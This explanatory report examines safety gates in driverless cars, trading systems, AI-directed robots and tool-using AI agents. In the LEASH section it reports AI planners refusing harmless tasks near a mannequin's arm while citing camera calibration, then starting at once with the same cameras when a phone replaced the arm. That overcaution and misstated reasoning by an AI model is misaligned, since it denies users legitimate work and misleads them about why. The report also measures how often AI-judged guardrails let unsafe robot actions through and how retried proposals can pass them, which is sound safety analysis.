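Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise said that with its software update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report does not explain how the updated software chose whether to remain stationary, or what it did when the location of an impact was uncertain. A correction should at least handle the original crash, but that does not show how the software would respond to other situations,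 such as a cyclist under the rear wheels.

Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to find out whether the fault could recur, and its driverless cars stayed on the road during that time. The day after the crash, engineering and safety staff had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

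Cruise's millions of miles of ordinary driving had given it almost no evidence about what the fallback would do after a car hit someone. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a review of 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, of which only five involved a collision.

Cruise did not tell regulators plainly about the dragging, which also delayed outside scrutiny of the pull-over. Its first two written reports to NHTSA left out the second movement, which the agency discovered from video it had requested. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not receive the full footage until 13 October, according to its order suspending Cruise's driverless testing (California DMV, 2023). Cruise's staff had also prepared a misleading explanation for NHTSA that the car pulled over because remote assistance had called the collision minor. The car was moving before remote assistance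 connected, so this cannot have been the reason.

The department issued its order on 24 October and also suspended commercial service. It found that the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some. To get its permits back, Cruise had to identify the root cause, show how it had tested its changes, provide an updated analysis of hazards to vulnerable road users, and assess whether moving off after a complete stop was an unreasonable risk.

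Cruise paused all its driverless cars on 26 October. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before restarting. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations, leaving no driverless fleet in which to observe the update.

### California's 2026 rules on clearing the road

California has since made it easier for emergency services to contact driverless car companies and move their cars. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also send an electronic order to clear an area, and California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that a company's cars must then leave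 or avoid it within two minutes. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that manufacturers must give first responders instructions for removing a car from the road and support their training. These measures make a stopped car less of a problem. If a firefighter can get it moved quickly, its designers have less reason to let it move by itself after a collision.

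Responders can also use the fast line to keep a car where it is. When firefighters reached the Cruise crash, about eight minutes after the impact, they spoke to remote assistance through the car and asked that it stay in place while they freed the woman. An order to clear the area could arrive during a rescue like this. A car that obeyed automatically might drag someone again, so its software would need to give a check for people around and underneath the car priority over the order.

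## Order limits at Citigroup in May 2022: hard blocks, warnings and gaps between them

A trading desk has a simpler fallback than a driverless car, because an order that a gate blocks never reaches the market, and the trader can correct it and try again. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The firm's gates blocked most of it, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in less than 14 minutes. One broad European share index fell at the same time to just over 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

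Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what each control did. Their fines totalled £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

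### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on a global share index, and the trader set out to offset part of Citigroup's resulting exposure by selling European shares. The desk's order system, PTE, could build a basket from an index, with the size entered either as a dollar value or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. At $7,684.40 a unit, that comes to about $446 billion, close to the $444 billion in both notices. The basket contained orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

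The trader then checked a field that normally shows the units multiplied by the index price. The feed supplying that price was down, so PTE used −1 instead and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader, who had expected to see 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them. A blank field would have been safer, because nobody could have mistaken it for the right answer.

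### The controls in sequence

PTE's gates included hard and soft blocks. Orders that got through went to CitiSmart, an electronic trading system. The trader had chosen a CitiSmart algorithm that divides each order into small "child" orders and spreads them over the day in line with the stock's usual trading volume.

| Control | Limit | Type | Who could dismiss it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each order | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Hard block | No trader | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
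| Value of each order | $50 million | Soft block | The trader | Dismissed |
| Order compared with the stock's average daily volume | 30% | Soft block | The trader | Dismissed |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Soft block | The trader | Triggered without showing the value; dismissed |
| Final confirmation | None | Display of the total | The trader | Showed about $196 billion; accepted |
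| Entry to CitiSmart | Usable data and an open market | Block | – | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Value of each order entering CitiSmart | $25 million | Alert only | – | 284 alerts; nobody escalated them |
| Price change since the order arrived | 15% | Suspension | Monitoring staff | Suspended 8 orders worth $2.4 billion |
| Three other controls, including one on message rates | – | Suspension | Monitoring staff | Suspended 234 orders worth about $161 billion |

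Subtracting the stopped and suspended orders from $444 billion leaves $26 billion, which is $1.4 billion more than the $24.6 billion the FCA gives for the 42 orders still free to trade. The lower figure may leave out the $1.4 billion of shares already sold, although rounding could also explain the difference.

CitiSmart's suspensions removed 86% of the value that reached its algorithm, but only after selling had begun. By the end, 283 of the 284 orders had partly traded. The PRA counts 234 alerts for message rates, which suggests most of the suspended orders were stopped because CitiSmart was sending instructions too fast, not because they were too large. The algorithm's slow schedule also helped, since it had sold only 0.7% of the $189 billion it received by the time the trader cancelled the rest.

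None of the monitoring staff caught the mistake. The team that normally watched these alerts had handed over to another desk because of planned leave, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. The covering desk noticed the market falling, rang other trading desks and checked the news, but did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 message-rate alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

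The trader discovered the error at 09:07, while checking that a colleague had booked the client's trade. The risk system showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive one of $1.075 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30.

### Limits on the parts and limits on the whole

The average order in the intended basket would have been worth about $166,000, so the $2 billion hard limit was some 12,000 times too high to catch a typical mistake in one stock. Even in the erroneous basket, the average order was only $1.27 billion. If a basket has n orders and each can be worth up to L, the most that can pass is

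n × L = 349 × $2 billion = $698 billion.

The entire $444 billion could therefore have stayed within the value limit if it had been spread evenly across the stocks. The hard blocks stopped 58 orders because some orders were much larger than others.

A lower limit on each order can still allow a very large basket. Citigroup cut its limit to $250 million three days after the incident, but a basket of 349 stocks could still reach $87 billion. A limit on the total value closes this gap. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the firm did not extend it to the European desk until 13 May 2022.

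Both regulators conclude that a hard limit on the total would have prevented the incident. Such a limit needs a total to check, and PTE evidently had some way of calculating one without the missing index price, because the soft limit on the basket triggered and the final confirmation gave the total for the remaining orders.

PTE also handled each blocked order separately. It removed 58 orders and let the other 291 continue, although 58 breaches in one basket were strong evidence that the whole basket was wrong. The remaining orders no longer matched the index, so they would have been a poor hedge even at the right size. PTE could have cancelled the whole basket whenever one order hit a hard block. One bad entry would then sometimes delay an otherwise good basket, but the trader could correct the entry and resubmit the basket.

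Another hard block in PTE rejected any order above 95% of a stock's average daily volume if the order was going straight to the system that sends orders to exchanges. Orders going through CitiSmart's algorithms faced only the 30% warning. The FCA found that the 95% limit would have cancelled every order in the basket. A volume-based limit also reflects market impact better than a fixed dollar limit, because an order of ordinary size for a very large company's stock may exceed a whole day's trading in a small company's.

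The $4 billion limit still leaves a wide range of basket sizes to the trader's judgement. It would not block a basket 69 times the intended size. If the soft limit on the basket is still $100 million, any total between the two limits produces only a warning. A lower hard limit would narrow the range but might block legitimate trades, and the right level depends on how large the desk's ordinary baskets are.

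### Why the trader dismissed 711 warnings

PTE listed all 711 of its warnings for the basket in one pop-up, 65 about hard blocks and 646 about soft ones. The pop-up showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. The warning about the basket's total value, which the desk calls "Wave notional", was at the bottom: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

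The trader chose "Override soft warnings" rather than "Cancel all" without scrolling down the list. PTE did not require anyone to read it first. The final confirmation then showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

The length of the list should have been a clue, but traders were used to the pop-up. In a smaller incident in November 2020, another warning in the same box failed to stop a mistaken instruction on the same desk. The trader involved said the box often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

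Suppose a desk sees the pop-up 20 times a day and makes one serious error a year. Over 250 working days, only one pop-up in 5,000 matters. A trader who clicks through every pop-up without reading it saves a little effort each time and is right 99.98% of the time. The developers of Auto GCAS worried that pilots would switch it off after false alarms. The pop-ups stay on even when traders ignore them, which makes it harder for managers to notice that the warnings have stopped working.

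Managers could have reviewed how often traders overrode warnings, known as soft blocks, and whether the traders were right to do so. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether overrides in PTE were appropriate.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), recommends making traders do something more deliberate than click, such as entering the order's details again. The choice of detail matters because a trader who typed 58 million into the units field a second time would only repeat the mistake, whereas one who had to copy out "$444 billion" would probably notice it.

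### Who can change a limit

Citigroup's electronic execution desk raised the limit on price changes from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Raising the limit was a reasonable response to the volatility, but the higher limit needed an expiry date. In the US, *Market Access*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, describes the same weakness at firms that had no procedure for returning temporary limits to their earlier values.

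A hard block can also be overridden in practice if traders can change its threshold. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a maximum-value limit in another system, 31 of them increases, without the required approval. The PRA reports that the traders did not know they needed approval.

### What the law requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) sets out brokers' duty to limit the financial exposure that comes with market access. Their controls must be reasonably designed to keep orders within pre-set credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The rule's text, which Nasdaq reproduces, requires them to do this "by rejecting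 orders", so a warning is not enough. Brokers must also guard against duplicate orders and against orders outside set limits on price or size, whether these arrive singly or over a short period. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the eight servers running Knight's order router. Old code on that server kept sending child orders without counting how many shares had already traded, and turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders it sent out. The account that collected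 the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop trading. Staff had received 97 automated emails about the fault before the market opened, and one attempted repair spread the fault to the other seven servers. Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

Citigroup had a similar fault in May 2021. Its technology team had switched off some checks in the system that sends orders to exchanges, because CitiSmart already performed them. A bug also disabled the check for duplicate orders. Four months later, the system produced more than a million child orders for one stock, at about 600 a second, before staff cancelled the parent order. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing controls within each system but never following an order through all the systems.

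In the EU, the MiFID II directive and its technical standard, RTS 6, require firms that use trading algorithms to limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages they send, and how often a strategy can repeat automatically. The UK also applies RTS 6, and the FCA and PRA have their own rules requiring suitable limits and systems that prevent erroneous orders. Citigroup broke both regulators' rules. Neither the US nor the European rules specify a dollar figure, so a firm can have every required type of limit and still set one too high.

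ESMA's briefing is not binding, but it is more specific about what counts as a hard block. Traders must not be able to override one, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first reviewed the limit properly. They also should not be able to avoid it by splitting a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. ESMA also says firms should check both the parent order and each child order, and keep a running total so that the child orders never add up to more than the parent. Such a total would have stopped Knight's router once it had filled the original orders.

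### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The market fall of May 2022 prompted ESMA (2024) to launch an EU-wide review of pre-trade controls. The review finished in 2025 and found that most investment firms had such controls, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust" (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025).

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) was more favourable, finding that all ten firms in its sample had adequate pre-trade controls. Many enforced them on internal servers so that orders that breached them could not leave the firm. However, some firms had not made clear who was responsible for the controls, some compliance staff understood them poorly, and some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement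 from two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The firms in the sample were specialists trading on their own account, so the results are limited evidence about manual order entry at a large bank, where Citigroup's error began.

ESMA's 2026 briefing also covers the use of AI in trading. Some firms use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of these signals when setting limits. It also advises them to consider retesting after they retrain a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so regulation comes mainly from the ordinary trading rules.

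Limits on value and volume are easy to apply to AI, but like spending caps for AI agents, they must cover the total as well as the parts. Soft blocks are harder to apply because they depend on someone reading the warning. If a model's signals go straight to market, the firm must either assign the warnings to monitoring staff with the time and authority to stop the orders, or replace the warnings with hard blocks.

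## Robots directed by AI models: distance limits and judgements of meaning

The distance between a robot and a person is a number, so a gate can enforce a limit on it without understanding the scene. For some of these gates, engineers can prove that the robot will never break the limit. Many newer robots take instructions in ordinary language and pass them to a general-purpose AI model. Much of the harm these robots could do has little to do with distance, and a gate against it has to judge what an action means. So far this has required another AI model, and nobody can prove that it will judge correctly.

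### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A control barrier function, h, measures how much room a machine has left. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. In the simple form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, the rule is that h must not shrink faster than a fixed multiple of its present value:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

Suppose a mobile robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. If the distance between them is d, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot drives straight at the person at speed v, h shrinks at rate v, so the rule becomes a speed limit:

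v ≤ γ(d − 0.5).

The table shows what happens with γ = 2 per second if the planner commands a constant 1.5 m/s. The filter sends the motors the permitted command closest to the planner's.

| Distance | Speed limit | Speed the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s, as requested |
| 1.25 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s, as requested |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
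| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The filter first intervenes when the robot is 1.25 m from the person. One second later the distance is 0.60 m, and after another second it is 0.51 m. The robot keeps getting closer to 0.5 m but never crosses it, because the speed limit falls to zero there. The limit applies only to movement towards the person, so the robot can still move sideways at any speed the planner commands.

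The value of γ determines how early the filter acts. With γ = 1, the robot would start slowing at 2.0 m and slow more gently. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, built a filter with a single setting of this kind at the engineering company Bosch. They proved that it keeps a system within its limits if the system is linear and the limits have a suitable shape. On an electric motor that needed a new command every 150 microseconds, the filter took at most 28 microseconds.

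The speed limit above assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, but following the limit requires braking at γv, which is 3 m/s² when the filter first acts. A robot that can brake at only 2 m/s² would exceed the limit. The designer could choose γ = 1, which requires only 1.5 m/s², or include the robot's speed in h. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the controller sets acceleration, its command has no immediate effect on a measure based on distance alone, so the simple rule cannot constrain that command.

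Small disturbances weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a slightly enlarged set. If a sloping floor pushed this robot towards the person at up to 0.1 m/s, the robot could come 0.1/γ, or 5 cm, inside the margin. A designer can allow for this by adding 5 cm to the margin.

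### When no command is allowed

Now suppose the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s. At a distance of 0.6 m, the robot's own speed must satisfy

v ≤ 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3 m/s,

so it has to back away at 0.3 m/s or faster. But if a second person is standing 0.55 m behind it, the same rule lets it reverse at no more than 0.1 m/s. No command satisfies both limits.

Gao and colleagues warn that a barrier filter can run out of permitted commands near the edge of the safe set, so it needs a separate fallback. Here the best fallback is probably to stop, although the first person may then walk into the robot. Standards for industrial robots that work beside people also cover such contact. In one method, the robot keeps a protective distance that allows for reaction time, stopping time and measurement error. Another method limits the robot's force and power so that a collision does less harm.

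A filter that keeps everyone safe can also stop the robot from finishing its job. If the destination is directly behind a stationary person, the robot described in the table slowly approaches until it is 0.5 m from the person and waits there indefinitely. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that adding a filter can prevent a controller from reaching a goal it would otherwise always reach. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points and the loops that a filtered system may repeat for ever.

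### Water over a laptop

A robot arm carries a full cup of water 30 cm above an open laptop. The arm hits nothing and stays within its distance and speed limits, but a spill would ruin the laptop. If the arm were holding a dry sponge, the same movement would be harmless. A rule based only on positions and speeds must either allow both movements or block both.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a filter that takes some of its limits from a language model. Cameras build a three-dimensional map of the labelled objects around the robot. For each object, the language model lists any unsafe positions for the robot's load, such as above, under or around the object. It also decides whether the robot should approach the object cautiously and whether the robot must keep its load level.

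For the cup and the laptop, the model classifies "above" as unsafe and specifies that the robot should be cautious and keep the cup upright. The software then fits a smooth shape around the laptop and stretches it upwards beyond the robot's reach. It defines h as positive outside this shape, and an ordinary barrier filter keeps the arm out. "Caution" changes how fast the arm may approach, much as a smaller γ would. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated the filter in a real kitchen, both with a person steering the arm and with a learned controller.

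The proof still shows that the arm will not enter the shape, but it does not show that the shape is in the right place. If the language model leaves the laptop off its list, or the vision system labels the laptop as a tray, the filter has no shape to enforce around it.

### A gate on plans and a gate on motions

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that no single gate can deal with both kinds of danger. A physical filter cannot recognise when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a model that can is too slow to prevent a collision. They therefore propose a decision gate, which checks a plan before the robot carries it out, and an action gate, which checks and corrects every movement command. Training the robot's own model to behave safely is not enough either, because if the training fails,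 nothing else checks the model's commands before they reach the motors.

The main example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop, still holding the pan. The proposed design instead turns the danger into a distance limit that the action gate can enforce. It raises the required clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, and the robot slows down, goes round the child and puts the pan down further away.

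Under the barrier rule with γ = 2, a robot 1.2 m from a stationary child could approach at 1.8 m/s with the ordinary clearance but at only 0.4 m/s with the larger one. If the child were already 0.8 m away when the clearance changed, the robot would be 0.2 m inside the margin and would have to back away at 0.4 m/s. In a narrow kitchen, it might not have room to do so. Kim, Chen and colleagues therefore want the decision gate to approve the plan only if the action gate can maintain the clearance, and otherwise to reject it or ask a person.

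The paper supports the design with argument and examples rather than experiments, and it acknowledges two practical problems. The decision gate may take too long, in which case the action gate would have to be more cautious while it waits. If the decision gate and the planner are both large AI models, they may also make the same mistakes because their training data is similar.

*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) divides the work differently for a robot that pours drinks. The language model may send only requests in a fixed format, with no positions or paths. Separate software turns each request into a movement and checks that the arm can make it without a collision. This prevents the language model from controlling the motors directly, but a well-formed request to pour water into the wrong container could still pass every check.

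### How LEASH works

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built gates that judge meaning and tested them on robot arms directly controlled by commercial AI models. The model acts as the planner, using camera images to propose the arm's movements step by step.

The tests consist of 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. Others are harmless in themselves but dangerous if carried out in the obvious way, such as moving a cup to a coaster when a laptop is in the way. In some tasks, a hand or a cat enters the target basket while the robot is moving. Other tasks include a note with false instructions or depend on something the user mentioned earlier, such as an allergy.

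LEASH has three gates. The task gate examines the instruction and the current camera images before planning starts, and it can end the task. The action gate reviews each proposed step before the robot carries it out. The commit gate pauses a long movement just before the gripper opens or the robot pours, because the target may have changed since the movement began. When the action or commit gate blocks an action, the planner has to propose something else or give up.

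A model called Jev makes these judgements. It is a "decision model", which answers a set question with a score rather than writing text. For each review, Jev receives 13 written safety rules, the user's instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and its last five actions, along with the step under review. It returns a score s between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning safer. The gate allows the step if

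s > τ.

The threshold τ is 0.5 for the task and action gates and 0.3 for the commit gate. A score of 0.4 would therefore block a proposed movement but allow the gripper to open. Jev doesn't output reasons, so the planner has to infer what was wrong with a rejected step.

In one simulated run, the planner proposed carrying a cup of water straight over a laptop. The action gate blocked the move, and the planner found a route around the laptop. The commit gate then checked that the cup was above the coaster before the gripper opened.

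### Harm with and without LEASH

The table gives the simulated results from 276 runs for each planner in each condition. "Harm" includes dangerous situations that caused no damage, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. "Safe success" usually means completing the task without harm, but for a harmful instruction it means refusing or stopping in time.

| Planner | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without | Safe success with |
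|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

On the physical robot, Astra, Sol, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each caused harm in two to five of 13 runs without LEASH and in none with it. xAI's Grok 4.7 caused harm in ten runs without LEASH and five with it. Thirteen runs without harm are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true harm rate of up to 21%. The simulated evidence is stronger, although the 276 runs are three repeats of 92 tasks, most of which are variations on 19 basic scenes.

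These figures do not show how much the gates contributed, because the planner had the 13 safety rules in the LEASH runs but not in the baseline runs. Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to test the parts separately, so they studied the logs instead. They found that the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful goals in simulation. Astra and Sol refused all the harmful instructions the gate let through.

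In simulation, the task gate judged 81% of instructions correctly, but a gate that approved everything would have scored about 62%, because that share of the instructions was acceptable. On the physical robot, ten of the 15 instructions were acceptable. The gate judged 11 correctly when Astra was the planner and ten when Sol was, so with Sol it did no better than approving everything. Zhu and colleagues suspect that poorer camera images reduced its accuracy on the physical robot.

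The safety rules also match the tests closely. One forbids carrying open containers of liquid over objects that water could damage, and others cover medicine limits, allergies and hazards such as metal in microwaves. The results are therefore good evidence that LEASH helps with dangers its designers anticipated, but weaker evidence about other dangers.

The gates matter more when the planner is weak. With Luna as the planner, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate, depending on which decision model scored them. Thirteen of Gemini's unsafe actions also passed. Strong planners proposed few harmful actions, so there were fewer for the gate to miss.

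### False refusals and delay

Zhu and colleagues report accuracies of 98% to 100% for the action and commit gates, but only for the actions that the gates approved. The robot never carried out the rejected actions, so nobody could observe whether they would have caused harm. The rate of false interventions at these two gates is therefore unknown.

LEASH seems to have noticeably reduced success in the tasks that depended on earlier information. Astra caused no harm in these tasks even without LEASH, and it succeeded in 30 of 45 runs without LEASH but 22 with it. The overall success rate doesn't show this loss because LEASH improved results on other tasks.

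Success also depended on which scoring model acted as the judge. In tasks where the planner had to find a safer route, Astra succeeded in 60% of runs with Jev as the judge and 87% with Luna, and caused no harm with either. The gap suggests that many of Jev's refusals were unnecessary. Luna is a poor planner but a better judge than Jev, though it took about 12 seconds per review, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds for Jev, and a task could need ten or more reviews.

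With Jev, the average run for Astra and Sol took 249 seconds instead of 245, and the gates accounted for less than 1% of the cost. The delay seems small partly because the planner is so slow, and it would matter much more for a robot working at human speed. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 75 cm in 1.5 seconds, so the image Jev approved could be badly out of date by the time the arm moved.

Some refusals came from the planners rather than the gates. On the physical robot, Astra, Sol, Gemini and Opus never completed either of two tasks that involved moving a knife near a person's hand, represented by a mannequin's arm, with or without LEASH. The models' stated reasons were camera accuracy and calibration, but they started work at once with the same cameras when the researchers replaced the arm with a phone or a power strip. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models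 overcautious around people. This caution makes the robot unlikely to cut anyone, but also unable to work as a kitchen assistant.

### Limits given in words or pictures

LEASH reviews whole steps. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that corrects the individual movements of simulated robot arms, as a barrier does, but lets users state the limit in words. The filter is "latent" because it works from an AI model's internal summary of the camera images and the instruction, rather than from measured positions.

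The method behind it, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, looks for the best that the robot could still do. For each state, it finds the largest safety margin that the robot can maintain from then on:

V(s) = the maximum, over all ways of acting, of the smallest future value of h.

If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. Engineers can compute V reliably for simple machines, but for a robot that works from camera images, a neural network has to estimate it. The filter lets an action through if its estimated margin is large enough. Otherwise, it tries a set of alternatives and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the original action.

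In one task, the robot had to move a block without touching certain objects. The unfiltered controller, which did not account for this restriction, collided with a forbidden object in 76% of runs. The camera-based filter reduced this to 46%, but it also reduced task completion from 100% of runs to 40%. In a wiping task, the filter reduced collisions from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt wiped up fell from 62% to about 6%.

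A filter could reduce collisions by avoiding everything, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether theirs avoided only the object the user had named. Each scene contained two objects, and the robot was instructed to avoid one. The controller drove the arm towards the forbidden object in one run and towards the permitted object in another. A perfect filter would prevent every contact in the first run and none in the second.

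| Task | Objects | Touched the permitted object | Touched the forbidden object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Seen in training | 74% | 26% |
| Moving a block | New | 60% | 52% |
| Wiping | Seen in training | 56% | 38% |
| Wiping | New | 70% | 56% |

The filter clearly responded to the words when the objects were familiar, especially in the block task. The difference in that task shrank from 48 percentage points to eight with new objects. If this test used about 50 scenes, as the main comparison did, a difference that small could easily be chance.

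Tabbara and colleagues also tested 11 vision-language models on detecting from images whether a robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures. Several others classified nearly every scene as safe. These tests predate the GPT-6 models, so newer models may do better.

Some limits are easier to show than to describe. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets in the wrong part of a table. A filter intervenes when it predicts that the scene will become too similar to the picture. A statistical method sets the similarity threshold so that the filter recognises at least a chosen share of failures, such as 90%, among cases like those used for calibration.

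That guarantee covers only the similarity measure. The filter also depends on a learned estimate of where the robot's actions will lead, and the calibration does not bound that estimate's errors. In a simulated driving test, Agrawal and colleagues started the vehicle only from positions where it could have avoided failure, and the learned fallback still failed in 7.6% of runs. A valid barrier function would have had no failures under the same ideal conditions.

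### Proof against relevance

Like Waymo's AI-based validation layer, LEASH is a hard gate, but neither comes with a proof that it will refuse when it should.

This matters more when the planner can try again. Suppose a gate wrongly approves a harmful proposal 5% of the time and the planner proposes ten variations. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. A barrier function applies the same limit to every variation. It can also run thousands of times a second. A safety inspector can see that the margin is 0.5 m and argue about whether it should be larger.

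The case for learned gates is that they can enforce a more relevant limit than distance. A barrier filter could guarantee that a robot arm never hits a bowl of water, yet still let the arm lower a phone into it. Homes also contain too many combinations of objects for engineers to write a rule for each one. The geometric guarantee itself depends on learned judgement, since a robot in a kitchen usually needs a vision system to locate people.

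The best argument for using both approaches is that they fail in different ways. In the LEASH trials, Grok and Luna struck the tabletop when controlling the physical robot, and Luna hit simulated people, partly because they controlled the arm badly. A distance limit is well suited to preventing such collisions, while a judge of meaning may not flag the plan that leads to them. A judge of meaning is well suited to the case of the phone and the bowl, which a distance limit may not catch.

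If the learned judge can only add limits or tighten them, as in the laptop and hot pan examples, the fixed distance limit still applies when the judge misses a danger. Its mistakes then mostly waste time, provided the stricter limit leaves the robot somewhere safe to go. Some useful tasks, however, require a looser limit. A robot cannot hand someone a cup while staying 0.5 m away, so something has to decide when it may come closer. If a learned judge decides this, its mistakes can remove the protection that the proof provided, and a fixed limit on force would have to protect the person instead.

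## Software agents: rules on what an AI may do with its tools

A software agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that send emails, transfer money, edit files or run code. The agent acts by writing a request to a tool. A request to transfer money, for example, gives the recipient and the amount in separate fields, and a gate can check either field exactly. This often makes a software agent's actions easier to check than a kitchen robot's, where the gate needs another AI model to predict from camera images what a movement will do.

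### Where the gate sits

An AI model uses a tool by writing a request, or tool call, that gives the tool's name and inputs. Without a gate, ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. A gate first checks the call against written rules, then allows it, refuses it or holds it until a person decides. As on a trading desk, refusal is usually a safe fallback, although it can leave a task half done.

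*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds its gate into LangChain, a toolkit for making agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, runs its gate as a separate service. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, this service checks tool calls outside the agent's code, so the rules apply however the developer built the agent. Both gates check only the calls that pass through them. If an agent can also run commands on a developer's computer, those commands may reach the same bank or database as the tool calls without being checked.

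### A written rule and an instruction in the prompt

AgentSpec includes a small language for writing rules. This one covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
  !is_to_family_member
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to transfer money, the gate tests whether the recipient is a family member. If not, the agent pauses until the user approves or cancels the payment. A rule can also stop the task, run a preset action or prompt the language model to reconsider. The last option is much weaker because it leaves the decision to the model that the gate is supposed to check.

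A developer could put the same request in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work: "Ask me before you send money to anyone outside the family." The model will usually comply, but the instruction is one of many inputs that influence the next tool call, and nothing checks the call against it. The AgentSpec rule makes the transfer wait for the user even if the model ignores all its instructions.

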